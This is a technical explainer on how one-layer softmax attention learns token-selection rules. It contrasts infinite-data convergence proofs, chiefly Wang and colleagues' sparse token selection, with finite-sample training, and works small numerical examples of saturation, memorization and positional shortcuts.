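# Attention layers trained on infinite data in theory and on finite samples in practice

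## Attention, selection rules and four ways of computing the gradient

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, uses attention to combine information from different places in its input. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or word pieces in a language model and abstract symbols or random vectors in most theoretical work. An attention layer computes a weighted average over the tokens, using adjustable parameters to compute the weights from the tokens themselves. Training sets those parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts them in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss, a measure of error.

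A typical theorem about attention is that when only a few positions hold the information needed for the answer, gradient training moves nearly all the attention weight to those positions. Most of the proofs assume the exact average gradient over infinitely many examples, and many also assume infinitely small steps. In practice, people train on a finite dataset, estimate the gradient from small batches and often go through the same data more than once. Whether the result still holds depends on how the gradient is computed and on how similar two outcomes must be to count as the same. The evidence comes mainly from one-layer models on synthetic tasks, where the experimenter knows which positions hold the needed information.

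### One layer of softmax attention

Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the tokens of a sequence, each a vector of $d$ numbers, and let $z$ be a query vector, which in next-token prediction is usually the last token. The layer first computes a score for every position,

$$s_j = x_j^\top W_K W_Q^\top z,$$

where $W_K$ (the key matrix) and $W_Q$ (the query matrix) are trainable. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

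$$a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(s_k)}.$$

Finally the layer averages the tokens with these weights and multiplies the average by two more trainable matrices, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$:

$$f = W_O W_V \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j x_j.$$

In a classification or next-token task, $f$ has one entry for each possible answer, and a second softmax converts these entries into probabilities. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, write the layer in this form and split it into a query-key circuit, $W_K W_Q^\top$, which determines the attention weights, and an output-value circuit, $W_O W_V$, which maps the average to a prediction. Other papers vary the details. For example, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scan and Snap*, divide the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, as standard transformers do, and leave the query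 token out of the average. A full transformer runs several such layers, or heads, in parallel and stacks the result with other components, which most of the theory omits.

The attention weights sum to one, and the attention mass on a position or set of positions is its share of that total. The attention gap is the mass on the correct token minus the largest mass on any wrong token. A selection rule is how a trained layer determines which positions get the mass. One such rule is "attend to the token after the previous trigger". A simpler one, used as an example below, is "attend to the marked token". It applies when one token in every sequence carries a marker and the answer is that token's label.

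Gradient descent changes the scores in a way that one can write down exactly. Let $h_j$ be the rate at which the loss on an example would fall if the coefficient on token $j$ alone grew, with the other coefficients held still. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = a_j \Big( h_j - \sum_{k} a_k h_k \Big).$$

Training therefore pushes a token's score up when the token helps the prediction more than the current weighted average does, and down when it helps less. If one token is right and all others are equally unhelpful, the push on the right token's score equals $a(1-a)$ times the difference in helpfulness, where $a$ is the attention mass on the right token. This factor approaches zero as $a$ approaches one, so learning slows down once most of the attention is on the right token. The helpfulness $h_j$ depends on the output and value matrices. While those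 are zero, no token helps and the scores do not change.

### Why theorists merge the key and query matrices

The scores depend on $W_K$ and $W_Q$ only through their product, so many theorists replace the product with a single trainable matrix $W$ and write $s_j = x_j^\top W z$. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does this and describes it as common in recent theoretical work.

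Merging the matrices simplifies the mathematics. Each score is then linear in the trainable parameters, and its derivative with respect to $W$ is the fixed matrix $x_j z^\top$. With separate matrices, the derivative with respect to $W_K$ contains the current value of $W_Q$ and vice versa, so the two matrices have to be tracked together. Different pairs of matrices can also give the same scores, since multiplying $W_K$ by any invertible matrix and compensating in $W_Q$ leaves every score unchanged. A merged matrix can also start at zero, which is convenient because all scores are then equal and the attention is uniform. If two separate matrices both start at zero, both derivatives vanish and training never begins.

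Tian and colleagues also absorb the token embeddings, so the trainable object is a table with one score for every ordered pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Each training sequence updates only its query token's row. For a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, the size they quote for one large language model, the table would have about 2.5 billion entries. They use it for analysis and say that optimizing it directly would be prohibitive.

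Merging leaves the set of functions that the layer can compute unchanged as long as the key and query matrices have an inner dimension of at least $d$. Practical heads use a smaller one, which limits the rank of the product. Even when the set of functions is the same, the path of training differs. Write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W$. Under infinitely small steps the merged matrix changes at the rate $-G$, while the product of separately trained matrices changes at the rate

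$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\,G\,W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top G.$$

The current weights multiply the gradient here, so directions that are already large grow faster. Vashisht and Ramaswamy describe this as close to training a merged matrix with a learning rate that rises over time.

Whether the key and query matrices are merged or separate can affect which solution training prefers and how the loss falls. In *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a classification problem where many weight settings fit the data. They show that training separate matrices favours a small nuclear norm of their product (the sum of its singular values), which favours low rank. Earlier work found that training a merged matrix favours a small Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries). In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear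 Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) study a layer without the softmax and find that the loss falls abruptly once with merged matrices, but in several drops separated by plateaus with separate ones.

The choice between merged and separate matrices may interact with the amount of data. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024), which also studies attention without the softmax, compares the two. They reached a similar weight structure when training sequences were plentiful, but separate matrices had lower error on new data when sequences were scarce. A theorem that assumes a merged matrix and infinite data therefore makes two simplifications, and it is not obvious that one can undo them one at a time.

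### Population loss and empirical loss

Write $\theta$ for all trainable parameters, $\zeta$ for one training example (a sequence together with its answer) and $\ell(\theta; \zeta)$ for the loss on that example. The population loss is the expected loss over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that generates the examples, and the empirical loss is the average over a finite set $\zeta_1, \dots, \zeta_n$ drawn from it:

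$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\zeta \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(\theta; \zeta)\big], \qquad L_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; \zeta_i).$$

Many papers write "risk" instead of "loss" in both names. Ideally one would minimize the population loss, but *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) calls that goal "untenable" without complete information about the distribution. Theorists of attention avoid this problem by choosing the distribution themselves. In the task that Wang and colleagues analyse, for instance, every token is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, a query specifies a random subset of $q$ positions, and the correct output is the average of the tokens at those positions. The population loss is half the expected squared distance between this average and the layer's output. Because all the distributions are known, one can work out the expectation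 and its gradient on paper. "Infinite data" in this literature usually means that the loss is an expectation instead of a sum over samples.

For a fixed $\theta$, the empirical loss $L_n(\theta)$ converges to the population loss $L(\theta)$ as $n$ grows, by the law of large numbers. *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives this as the reason for minimizing the empirical loss in practice. If the loss on single examples has a standard deviation of 1, the average over ten thousand examples is typically within about 0.01 of its expectation. But the argument holds only if $\theta$ is chosen without using the sample, which is not how training works. For example, a model that stores the answer to each training sequence and guesses on every other has an empirical loss of zero for any $n$, but a population loss near that of pure guessing.

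The number of examples, $n$, counts sequences and is separate from the length of each sequence. A proof can take either to infinity. Tian and colleagues assume very long sequences, so that the frequency of each token within a sequence matches its probability. This removes the randomness within each example, but it is separate from any assumption about $n$. Work on in-context learning, where the prompt itself contains worked examples of a problem, also distinguishes two counts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) uses $P$ for the number of training sequences and $N$ for the context length. The sample complexity of a procedure is the number of training sequences sufficient, or necessary, to reach a stated accuracy with high probability.

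### Four training procedures

The table lists the procedures from the most idealized to the closest to ordinary practice. In the formulas, $\eta$ is the step size, also called the learning rate.

| Procedure | Update | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Population gradient flow | $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$ | nothing: the reference case |
| Population gradient descent | $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$ | step-size error |
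| One-pass SGD | $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta_t; \zeta_t)$, with $\zeta_t$ fresh | minibatch noise |
| Fixed-corpus training | $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta_t; \zeta_{i_t})$, with $i_t$ from $1, \dots, n$ and repeats | dependence between weights and reused data |

Population gradient flow is a differential equation. Zhang and colleagues note that it describes gradient descent in the limit of a small learning rate. The starting point determines the whole path, and the population loss never rises along it.

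The last property does not hold for finite steps. Over a time interval of length $\eta$, the flow bends as the gradient changes, while a gradient step follows the initial gradient in a straight line. To leading order, the two end points differ by $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 L\,\nabla L$, where $\nabla^2 L$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This error is negligible for small steps. For the one-dimensional loss $L(\theta) = \lambda\theta^2/2$ with $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, the flow multiplies $\theta$ by 0.905 and the gradient step multiplies it by 0.9. With $\eta\lambda = 2.5$, the flow multiplies it by 0.08 and the step by $-1.5$, so gradient descent diverges even though the flow converges. We can therefore conclude little about large learning rates from a proof for the flow unless we add a bound on the step size.

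One-pass SGD (stochastic gradient descent) replaces the expectation by an actual example, or by a minibatch of $B$ examples, and discards it after use. The gradient on the batch equals the population gradient plus a random error, the minibatch noise, whose variance shrinks in proportion to $1/B$. What keeps the procedure close to the theory is that $\zeta_t$ has played no part in producing $\theta_t$. On average over the draw of the new example, the step therefore points exactly along the population gradient:

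$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell(\theta_t; \zeta_t) \,\big|\, \theta_t\big] = \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) describe one-pass SGD as a noisy discretization of gradient flow on the population loss. They also note that because each example is used in only one step, a bound on the number of steps also bounds the number of examples.

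A rough calculation shows how the noise depends on the number of examples. Suppose the flow needs time $\tau$ to reach the selection rule. One-pass SGD then needs about $\tau/\eta$ steps and $n = B\tau/\eta$ examples. If the noise in a single-example gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ throughout, the independent errors of all steps add up to a total variance of $\eta^2 (\tau/\eta)\,\sigma^2/B = \tau^2\sigma^2/n$. Smaller steps and larger batches both reduce this variance by using more examples. The calculation ignores how earlier errors change later gradients, which can be important. Near a starting point where the population gradient almost vanishes, a small random displacement may outweigh the signal for a long time.

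Noise also has an effect that does not average out. Arnaboldi and colleagues rescale the weight vector to a fixed length after every step and approximate the resulting dynamics by a differential equation. The rescaling adds a term equal to half the step size times the expected squared length of the gradient, which reduces the weights' alignment with the target direction. This term includes the noise because the expected squared length of a random gradient is the squared length of its mean plus its variance. It disappears only as the step size goes to zero.

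Fixed-corpus training reuses the same $n$ examples. It may use all of them in every step (full-batch training), go through them in shuffled order for several epochs, or draw them at random with replacement. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) describes these variants side by side. The first epoch of shuffled training uses each example once, so it is indistinguishable from one-pass SGD. From the second epoch on, $\theta_t$ depends on the examples used to compute its next gradient, and the equation above fails. For instance, an example that the model has already fitted yields a small gradient where a fresh one might yield a large one. In full-batch training, this dependence begins after the first step, because that step uses every example.

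The earlier single-pass bound on the population loss in *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) also requires each update to use fresh samples from the distribution.

The cost of the dependence has an exact expression. Let $\hat\theta$ be the result of training on the whole set, and let $\hat\theta^{(i)}$ be the result of the same procedure after someone replaces example $i$ by an independent new one. Vary, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension*, start from the identity

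$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat\theta) - L_n(\hat\theta)\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat\theta^{(i)}; \zeta_i) - \ell(\hat\theta; \zeta_i)\big].$$

The expected difference between population and empirical loss is the average amount by which the loss on an example would rise if that example were left out of training. This amount is close to zero for a layer that has learned a general selection rule, because it could learn the same rule from the other examples, but large for a layer that has stored the example.

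Some proofs do not fit a single row of the table. For example, Sheen and colleagues study gradient flow on the empirical loss, which combines infinitely small steps with a finite, endlessly reused dataset. For the questions here, this is fixed-corpus training without step-size error. The word "flow" in a theorem therefore does not indicate that the theorem assumes infinite data.

### Four meanings of "the same selection rule"

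Suppose a theorem shows that population gradient flow selects the marked token, and someone then trains the layer on ten thousand sequences. One could check at least four things to say that the layer has reached the same rule.

The weakest is ranking, which requires only that the right position have the highest score on fresh inputs. This is equivalent to a positive attention gap, however small.

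Saturation is a stronger condition, which requires nearly all the attention mass to lie on the right position. Sheen and colleagues observe that softmax gives wrong tokens a positive weight at any finite value of the parameters. Full saturation therefore needs infinite scores, and a statement about a finite run has to name a threshold such as 0.99. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) prove instead that the direction of the attention weights converges to a maximum-margin solution, which separates selected from unselected tokens by the widest margin for its length, while the length of the weights grows without bound.

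A third check is whether the model predicts correctly on fresh data, regardless of its attention weights. The population loss and accuracy on a test set from the same distribution both measure this.

The last check tests whether the predictions remain correct when the distribution changes, with the relevant token in positions it never occupied in training or with longer sequences. Wang and colleagues, for example, evaluate the loss on sequences longer than those used in training.

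These checks can give different answers about the same layer, and a small constructed example with ten positions is enough to show it. One position is right, and the nine others have equal scores. If the right score leads by $\Delta$, the mass on the right position is

$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + 9}.$$

Vashisht and Ramaswamy derive the same expression for a layer with $m$ relevant and $n$ background tokens, with $m e^{\Delta}$ in place of $e^{\Delta}$ and $n$ in place of 9.

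| Score lead $\Delta$ | Mass on the right position | Attention gap | Factor $a(1-a)$ in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.9995 | 0.0004 |

At a lead of 2, the ranking is correct but attention is far from saturated, so whether the prediction is right depends on the labels of the other nine tokens. Suppose the right token is labelled "red" and the output is the label with the largest total share of attention. If the other nine tokens all have different labels, the output is red, with a share of 0.45 against 0.06 for each of the others. If all nine are labelled "blue", the output is blue, with a share of 0.55, which is wrong even though the layer ranks every position correctly. The lead would have to exceed $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for the output to be red in that case.

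A layer can also predict correctly without selecting the right token. Suppose the nine other tokens are filler that contributes nothing to the output, there are five possible answers, and the output weights multiply the content of the right token by 100. With a lead of 0, attention is uniform and the right token has a mass of only 0.10, yet the correct answer receives an output of 10 and the others receive 0, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9998. The loss is then almost zero, and so is the gradient that could have sharpened the attention. To detect such cases, Vashisht and Ramaswamy plot each example's attention mass on the relevant tokens against the predicted probability of the correct class. Examples from such a layer fall in the corner with high confidence and low mass.

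Two layers can pass the first three checks on fresh data from the training distribution, and have the same population loss, yet behave differently when the layout changes. Suppose the marked token is at position 4 in every training sequence. One layer adds 10 to the score of the token at position 4, and another adds 10 to the score of the token that carries the marker. Both put a mass of 0.9996 on the right token. If the marked token moves to position 7, its mass is still 0.9996 in the layer that responds to the marker but drops to 0.00005 in the layer that responds to position.

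The marked token's mass can fall as the input gets longer, even when the layer has learned the right rule. At a lead of 5, the token has 94 per cent of the mass among ten positions but only 13 per cent among a thousand. At a lead of 10, it has 96 per cent among a thousand. A failure on long sequences may therefore mean that the layer learned the wrong rule, or that it learned the right one with too small a lead.

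### Four outcomes of finite training

For a run on finite data, or a theorem about one, the possible results fall into four groups.

The layer may learn the same rule as it would under the population gradient. This means that it ranks the right position first, gives that position attention mass above a stated threshold, and predicts correctly on fresh data and after a change of layout. Few results cover all of these properties, so the strength of a claim of "the same rule" depends on which ones were checked. For instance, a bound on the population loss doesn't show where the attention mass lies.

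An unfinished rule ranks the right position first, or has begun to favour it, but has not saturated. More training may complete the rule, or it may stay unfinished because the loss is already near zero. Its predictions can be right or wrong, as the red and blue labels show.

Memorization means that the layer fits the training examples through features peculiar to them, such as an irrelevant token that occurs in only one sequence. The empirical loss is low, but the population loss stays high. Memorization requires reused data, because under one-pass SGD each example is used only once, so fitting its peculiar features can lower the loss on later steps only by accident.

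A positional shortcut is a selection rule that uses only a token's position. It works on the training distribution but fails when the layout changes, like the layer that favours position 4. A test set from the training distribution exposes memorization but not a positional shortcut, and if the layout never varies in that distribution, more examples from it do not help. Attention maps from the original layout cannot distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule either, because both rules put the mass on the right token. Distinguishing them requires moving that token to a different position.

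## What infinite data does in the convergence proofs

A proof that gradient training finds a selection rule has to track every parameter of the layer through the whole run. The population loss makes this much easier when the data distribution is symmetric, because most entries of the expected gradient are then exactly zero and the rest are tied to one another. A matrix with thousands of entries can therefore only grow or shrink along one fixed direction, and the proof only has to track its size. On a finite sample, the entries that were zero become small random numbers, and the argument no longer works as it stands. The theorem of Wang and colleagues on sparse token selection is a good example because they treat softmax attention, start the parameters at zero and write out every cancellation.

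### Sparse token selection

In this task, the input is $T$ Gaussian tokens of dimension $d$, and the answer is the average of the $q$ randomly chosen tokens that the query names. The right selection rule puts an attention weight of $1/q$ on each named position and none elsewhere, whatever the tokens contain. Wang and colleagues took the task from earlier work by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky because it separates attention from fully connected networks. They prove that a fully connected network needs at least $Td$ units in its first layer to make the error small, while an attention layer needs a width of order $d + q\log T$.

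The layer has to know where each token stands. Its input at position $j$ is therefore a longer vector $u_j$, which stacks the token $x_j$ on a positional encoding $e_j$. The query $z$ carries no token in the simplest version, only the sum of the encodings of the named positions. With a merged key-query matrix $W$ and a merged output-value matrix $V$, the layer computes

$$s_j = u_j^\top W z, \qquad f = V\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j u_j,$$

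where the $a_j$ are the softmax weights of the scores $s_j$.

The simplest encoding is one-hot, where $e_j$ has a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. This makes the layer as wide as the sequence is long, so the main theorem uses random encodings instead. Each position gets a vector of random signs, scaled to length one, whose dimension grows only with $q\log T$. Any two encodings are nearly orthogonal, with overlap at most a small constant $\delta$. The query contains a combination of encodings whose overlap is exactly 1 with the encoding of each named position and at most $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ with any other, which is 0.125 for $\delta = 0.1$. The encodings change at every evaluation, and the model's output in the theorem is the average over all of them, so the proof takes an expectation over the encodings as well as over the data.

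For one-hot encodings, $2 \le q < T/4$ and a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/(20d^2)$, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent from $W = 0$ and $V = 0$ brings the population loss below any small $\epsilon$ after

$$t = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{T^2 d}{\eta\,\epsilon}\right)$$

steps, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Random encodings add a term of order $T^{(2-2\delta)/(1-3\delta)}/\eta$, in which the exponent lies between 2 and about 2.6 for the values of $\delta$ that the theorem allows. Neither bound contains a number of examples, because every step uses the exact expected gradient.

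### How the expectation cancels most of the gradient

The argument for one-hot encodings is an induction over the training steps. Suppose that at some step the two matrices have the form

$$V = \alpha\,\big[\,I_d \;\; 0\,\big], \qquad W = \Delta\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I_T - \tfrac{1}{T}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \end{bmatrix},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is the matrix of ones. This is true at the start, with $\alpha = \Delta = 0$. Such a $W$ gives each named position a score that exceeds every other score by $\Delta$, so $\Delta$ is the score lead of the previous section. What remains to show is that the next step changes $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ and nothing else.

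Let $c_j$ be the weight that token $j$ should have in the output minus the weight it does have. This is $1/q - \alpha a_j$ for a named position and $-\alpha a_j$ for any other. The error on an example is then $r = \sum_j c_j x_j$. Gradient descent moves $V$ in the direction $\mathbb{E}\big[r\,(\sum_k a_k u_k)^\top\big]$. Given the named positions, the part of this that acts on tokens is

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k} c_j\, a_k\, \mathbb{E}\big[x_j x_k^\top\big] = \Big(\sum_j c_j a_j\Big) I_d .$$

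For a $W$ of the assumed form, the weights $a_k$ and $c_j$ depend on the named positions and not on the tokens, so they can be taken out of the expectation. Two different tokens are independent with mean zero, so $\mathbb{E}[x_j x_k^\top] = 0$ whenever $j \ne k$, which removes all but $T$ of the $T^2$ terms. For $j = k$ the expectation is the identity matrix, so the off-diagonal entries vanish too. Every term in the block of $V$ that acts on the encodings contains just one token, whose mean is zero, so the whole block vanishes.

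The push on score $j$ is $a_j(h_j - \sum_k a_k h_k)$, where $h_j$ measures how much extra weight on token $j$ would help. In this model $h_j = \alpha\, r^\top x_j$, and $W$ moves along the expected value of $\sum_j a_j(h_j - \sum_k a_k h_k)\,u_j z^\top$. In the rows of $W$ that act on tokens, the update consists of products of three Gaussian factors, one from $u_j$ and two from $h$. Replacing every token by its negative flips the sign of each product but leaves the distribution unchanged, so the expectation equals its own negative and is therefore zero.

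In the remaining rows, which read positions, $\mathbb{E}[h_j] = \alpha d\, c_j$, and the last average is over the random choice of positions. Every set of $q$ positions is equally likely, so renumbering the positions cannot change the result. All $T$ diagonal entries of the block are therefore equal, and so are all the off-diagonal ones. The pushes within a sequence also sum to zero, because the softmax weights always sum to one. Each off-diagonal entry is therefore $-1/(T-1)$ times a diagonal entry, which makes the block a multiple of $I_T - \tfrac{1}{T}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. The matrices keep their form after the step and, by induction, for the whole run.

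With random encodings, permuting the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves the distribution of the encodings unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the expected gradient for that block of $W$ must be a multiple of the identity. Wang and colleagues cannot compute exactly how fast the two remaining numbers change in this case, so they bound the speed from above and below.

### The reduced dynamics in a small case

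Let $p$ be the total attention mass on the named positions, and measure training time as $\tau = \eta t$. For small steps, the two remaining numbers follow

$$\frac{d\alpha}{d\tau} = \frac{p}{q} - \alpha\left(\frac{p^2}{q} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{T-q}\right),$$

$$\frac{d\Delta}{d\tau} = \frac{\alpha d}{T-1}\; p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{q} - \alpha\left(\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{T-q}\right)\right].$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ also appeared in the previous section, where it slowed learning near saturation. The bracketed term is the difference in $c_j$ between a named position and any other.

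Take ten positions, two of which the query names, and tokens of dimension five. Then

$$\frac{d\alpha}{d\tau} = \frac{p}{2} - \alpha\left(\frac{p^2}{2} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{8}\right), \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{d\tau} = \frac{5\alpha}{9}\,p(1-p)\left[\frac12 - \alpha\left(\frac p2 - \frac{1-p}{8}\right)\right],$$

with $p = e^{\Delta}/(e^{\Delta}+4)$. The layer has 300 parameters, but these two equations describe the whole run. Solving them numerically gives the following path.

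| Time $\tau$ | Score lead $\Delta$ | Mass $p$ on the named positions | Output scale $\alpha$ | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 1.09 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 1.44 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 1.88 | 0.62 | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2.47 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.035 |
| 1000 | 3.83 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.0024 |

Because $V$ starts at zero, the output scale $\alpha$ grows first, which then causes the attention to move towards the named tokens. The scale overshoots its final value of 1 because the average still dilutes the named tokens with others, and a larger scale partly compensates for that. This overshoot is the delicate part of the proof, because if $\alpha$ grew too large, the bracket in the second equation would turn negative and the attention would move back towards the wrong tokens. Wang and colleagues rule this out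 by showing that $\alpha$ stays below an upper bound that changes during training, and that $\Delta$ cannot decrease while $\alpha$ is below that bound.

The table also shows that, even with perfect gradients, training can satisfy one meaning of "the same selection rule" long before another. The ranking is right as soon as $\Delta$ is positive, but at $\tau = 1000$ about 8 per cent of the mass is still on wrong tokens. For large $\tau$, the loss is about $(T-1)/(4\tau)$, while the misplaced mass $1-p$ shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, so $\tau$ must quadruple to halve it. The theorem allows a step size of at most 0.002 here, so $\tau = 1000$ corresponds to at least 500,000 steps.

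### What a finite sample puts back

On a sample of $n$ examples, an entry whose expectation is zero becomes a random number of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is its standard deviation on a single example.

The first step can be worked out exactly. Starting from zero, the expected gradient for the token part of $V$ has $1/T$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and on a single example the off-diagonal entries have standard deviation $1/\sqrt{qT}$. In the small case this means 0.1 on the diagonal against random entries of about 0.022 for a hundred examples and 0.0022 for ten thousand. Each entry is small, but there are $d(d-1)$ of them. Their combined length, relative to that of the diagonal, is

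$$\sqrt{\frac{(d-1)\,T}{q\,n}}.$$

For $d = 100$, $T = 200$ and $q = 3$, the signal and the noise have equal norm at $n = 6{,}600$. This shows that the number of examples has to be compared with the dimension and the sequence length. However, $6{,}600$ is not a sample complexity, because it concerns a single step and a layer can tolerate a good deal of noise in harmless directions.

The attention matrix is noisier. In the small case with $\alpha = 1$ and uniform attention, the expected push is 0.04 on each diagonal entry of the position block and $-0.0044$ on each off-diagonal entry. The push on an off-diagonal entry has a standard deviation of 0.072 for a single example and about 0.007 when averaged over a hundred, which is still larger than the magnitude of its expected value. Some named positions will then draw attention to particular unnamed ones by chance.

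The more serious problem is that after one noisy step, the rows of $W$ that read tokens are no longer zero, so the attention weights depend on the contents of the tokens. Every cancellation above relied on the attention weights being independent of those contents. The proof can no longer move the weights outside the expectation, and the products of three Gaussian factors gain further factors that depend on the same tokens. Even the expected gradient at the new point has nonzero entries where the induction assumed zeros. A finite-sample proof therefore has to bound the feedback between 225 parameters in the small case, instead of working with two equations for two numbers. The other 75 parameters never move, because they multiply the empty token part of the query.

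In one-pass SGD these random terms partly cancel over time, but in fixed-corpus training the same terms recur at every step with the same sign. For example, if the second coordinate of the answers happens to correlate with the first coordinate of the average token in the sample, a nonzero off-diagonal entry in $V$ lowers the empirical loss at every step but raises the population loss.

Data augmentation can restore some of the lost symmetry. If the training set contains, for every example, a copy with all tokens and the answer negated, then every term with an odd number of token factors cancels exactly, however small $n$ is. In full-batch training from zero, this keeps the encoding part of $V$ and the token rows of $W$ at zero throughout, so attention never depends on content. The off-diagonal entries in the token part of $V$ do not cancel, because they contain two token factors, and the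 irregularities in the position block also remain. In the proof, infinite data acts as perfect augmentation, making every symmetry of the distribution hold exactly in the sample.

Wang and colleagues tested their theory by simulation with $T = 200$, $q = 3$, $d = 5$ and random encodings of dimension 170. They drew a new batch of 256 examples and one new set of encodings at every step. The loss approached zero roughly as $1/t$, and both matrices turned towards the predicted directions. This is good evidence that the reduced dynamics hold under minibatch noise at this scale, but weaker evidence about scarce data, because the experiment never reuses a sequence and ten thousand steps use 2.56 million of them.

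### Three other guarantees

Other proofs from the same period use the expectation in a similar way, with different models and different starting points.

For in-context regression, each prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from a linear function $y = w^\top x$ and one unlabeled input, and the function changes from prompt to prompt. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, study a linear attention layer for this task. They drop the softmax and merge the key matrix with the query matrix and the value matrix with the output matrix. They train on the population loss, which corresponds to an infinite number of training prompts, each of finite length. They prove that gradient flow on this loss reaches a global minimum from a suitable random start, although the loss is not convex. At this minimum, the layer's error on new prompts is competitive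 with that of the best linear predictor. The result doesn't concern attention mass or saturation, because the weights of linear attention do not sum to one.

Single-location regression is closer to the marked-token example. In *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) consider sequences of $L$ Gaussian tokens in which one token determines the answer, at a position that varies from sequence to sequence. The relevant token has a mean along an unknown direction $k^\star$, while all others have mean zero. The answer is the relevant token's component along a second unknown direction $v^\star$, plus noise. If all positions are equally likely and the sequence is long, the best linear model on the whole sequence does no better than always predicting zero.

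Their predictor replaces the softmax by the error function, a smooth curve that rises from $-1$ to 1:

$$f = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \operatorname{erf}(\lambda\, x_\ell^\top k)\; x_\ell^\top v .$$

The trainable parameters are two unit vectors $k$ and $v$, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the predictor separates tokens. Because the Gaussian noise in the tokens has the same distribution in every direction, the population loss can depend only on the inner products between $k$, $v$, and the unknown directions $k^\star$ and $v^\star$. Since $k^\star$ and $v^\star$ are assumed orthogonal, five inner products remain, and Marion and colleagues derive a closed formula for the loss in terms of them.

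Five coupled nonlinear equations were still too many for a convergence proof. The proof therefore assumes that training starts where three of the five products are zero. Projected gradient descent, which rescales both vectors to length one after every step, keeps those three products at zero, so only $k^\top k^\star$ and $v^\top v^\star$ change. For a small enough step size and almost every such starting point, the vectors converge to the right directions, up to a common sign that does not affect the predictions, but the theorem gives no convergence rate.

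The third guarantee covers a family of tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, train an attention layer to imitate a "teacher" that averages $K$ fixed positions for each output, then applies a fixed matrix and possibly a simple nonlinearity. Convolution with average pooling, graph convolution on regular graphs, and a version of sparse token selection where the positions are the same in every example all have this form. They prove that the excess population loss after $t$ steps of gradient descent is of order $1/t$, with matching upper and lower bounds. They note that Wang and colleagues had an upper bound of order $\log(t)/t$ for the version of sparse token selection in which the query specifies the positions.

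The lower bound means that slow convergence comes from the model and the algorithm, and that no amount of data can speed it up at a constant step size. If attention is still diffuse after a finite run, the run may have been too short.

| Guarantee | Attention model | Assumptions besides infinite data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Softmax, merged key-query matrix | Start at zero; Gaussian tokens; uniformly random positions; output averaged over random encodings | Population loss falls below any $\epsilon$, with a bound on the number of steps |
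| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | No softmax, two merged matrices | Suitable random start; infinitely small steps; Gaussian inputs | Global minimum of the population loss |
| Marion and colleagues | Error function in place of softmax, two unit vectors | Start on a set that depends on the unknown directions; orthogonal directions; Gaussian tokens | Recovery of both directions, without a rate |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | Softmax of positions only, merged key-query matrix | Gaussian tokens; label noise with mean zero and independent of the input | Excess loss of order $1/t$, and no faster |

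### Failures that more data would not cure

If training on a finite dataset does not behave as one of these theorems predicts, the size of the dataset is only one possible reason, because in the same papers training sometimes fails even with exact gradients or a fresh batch at every step.

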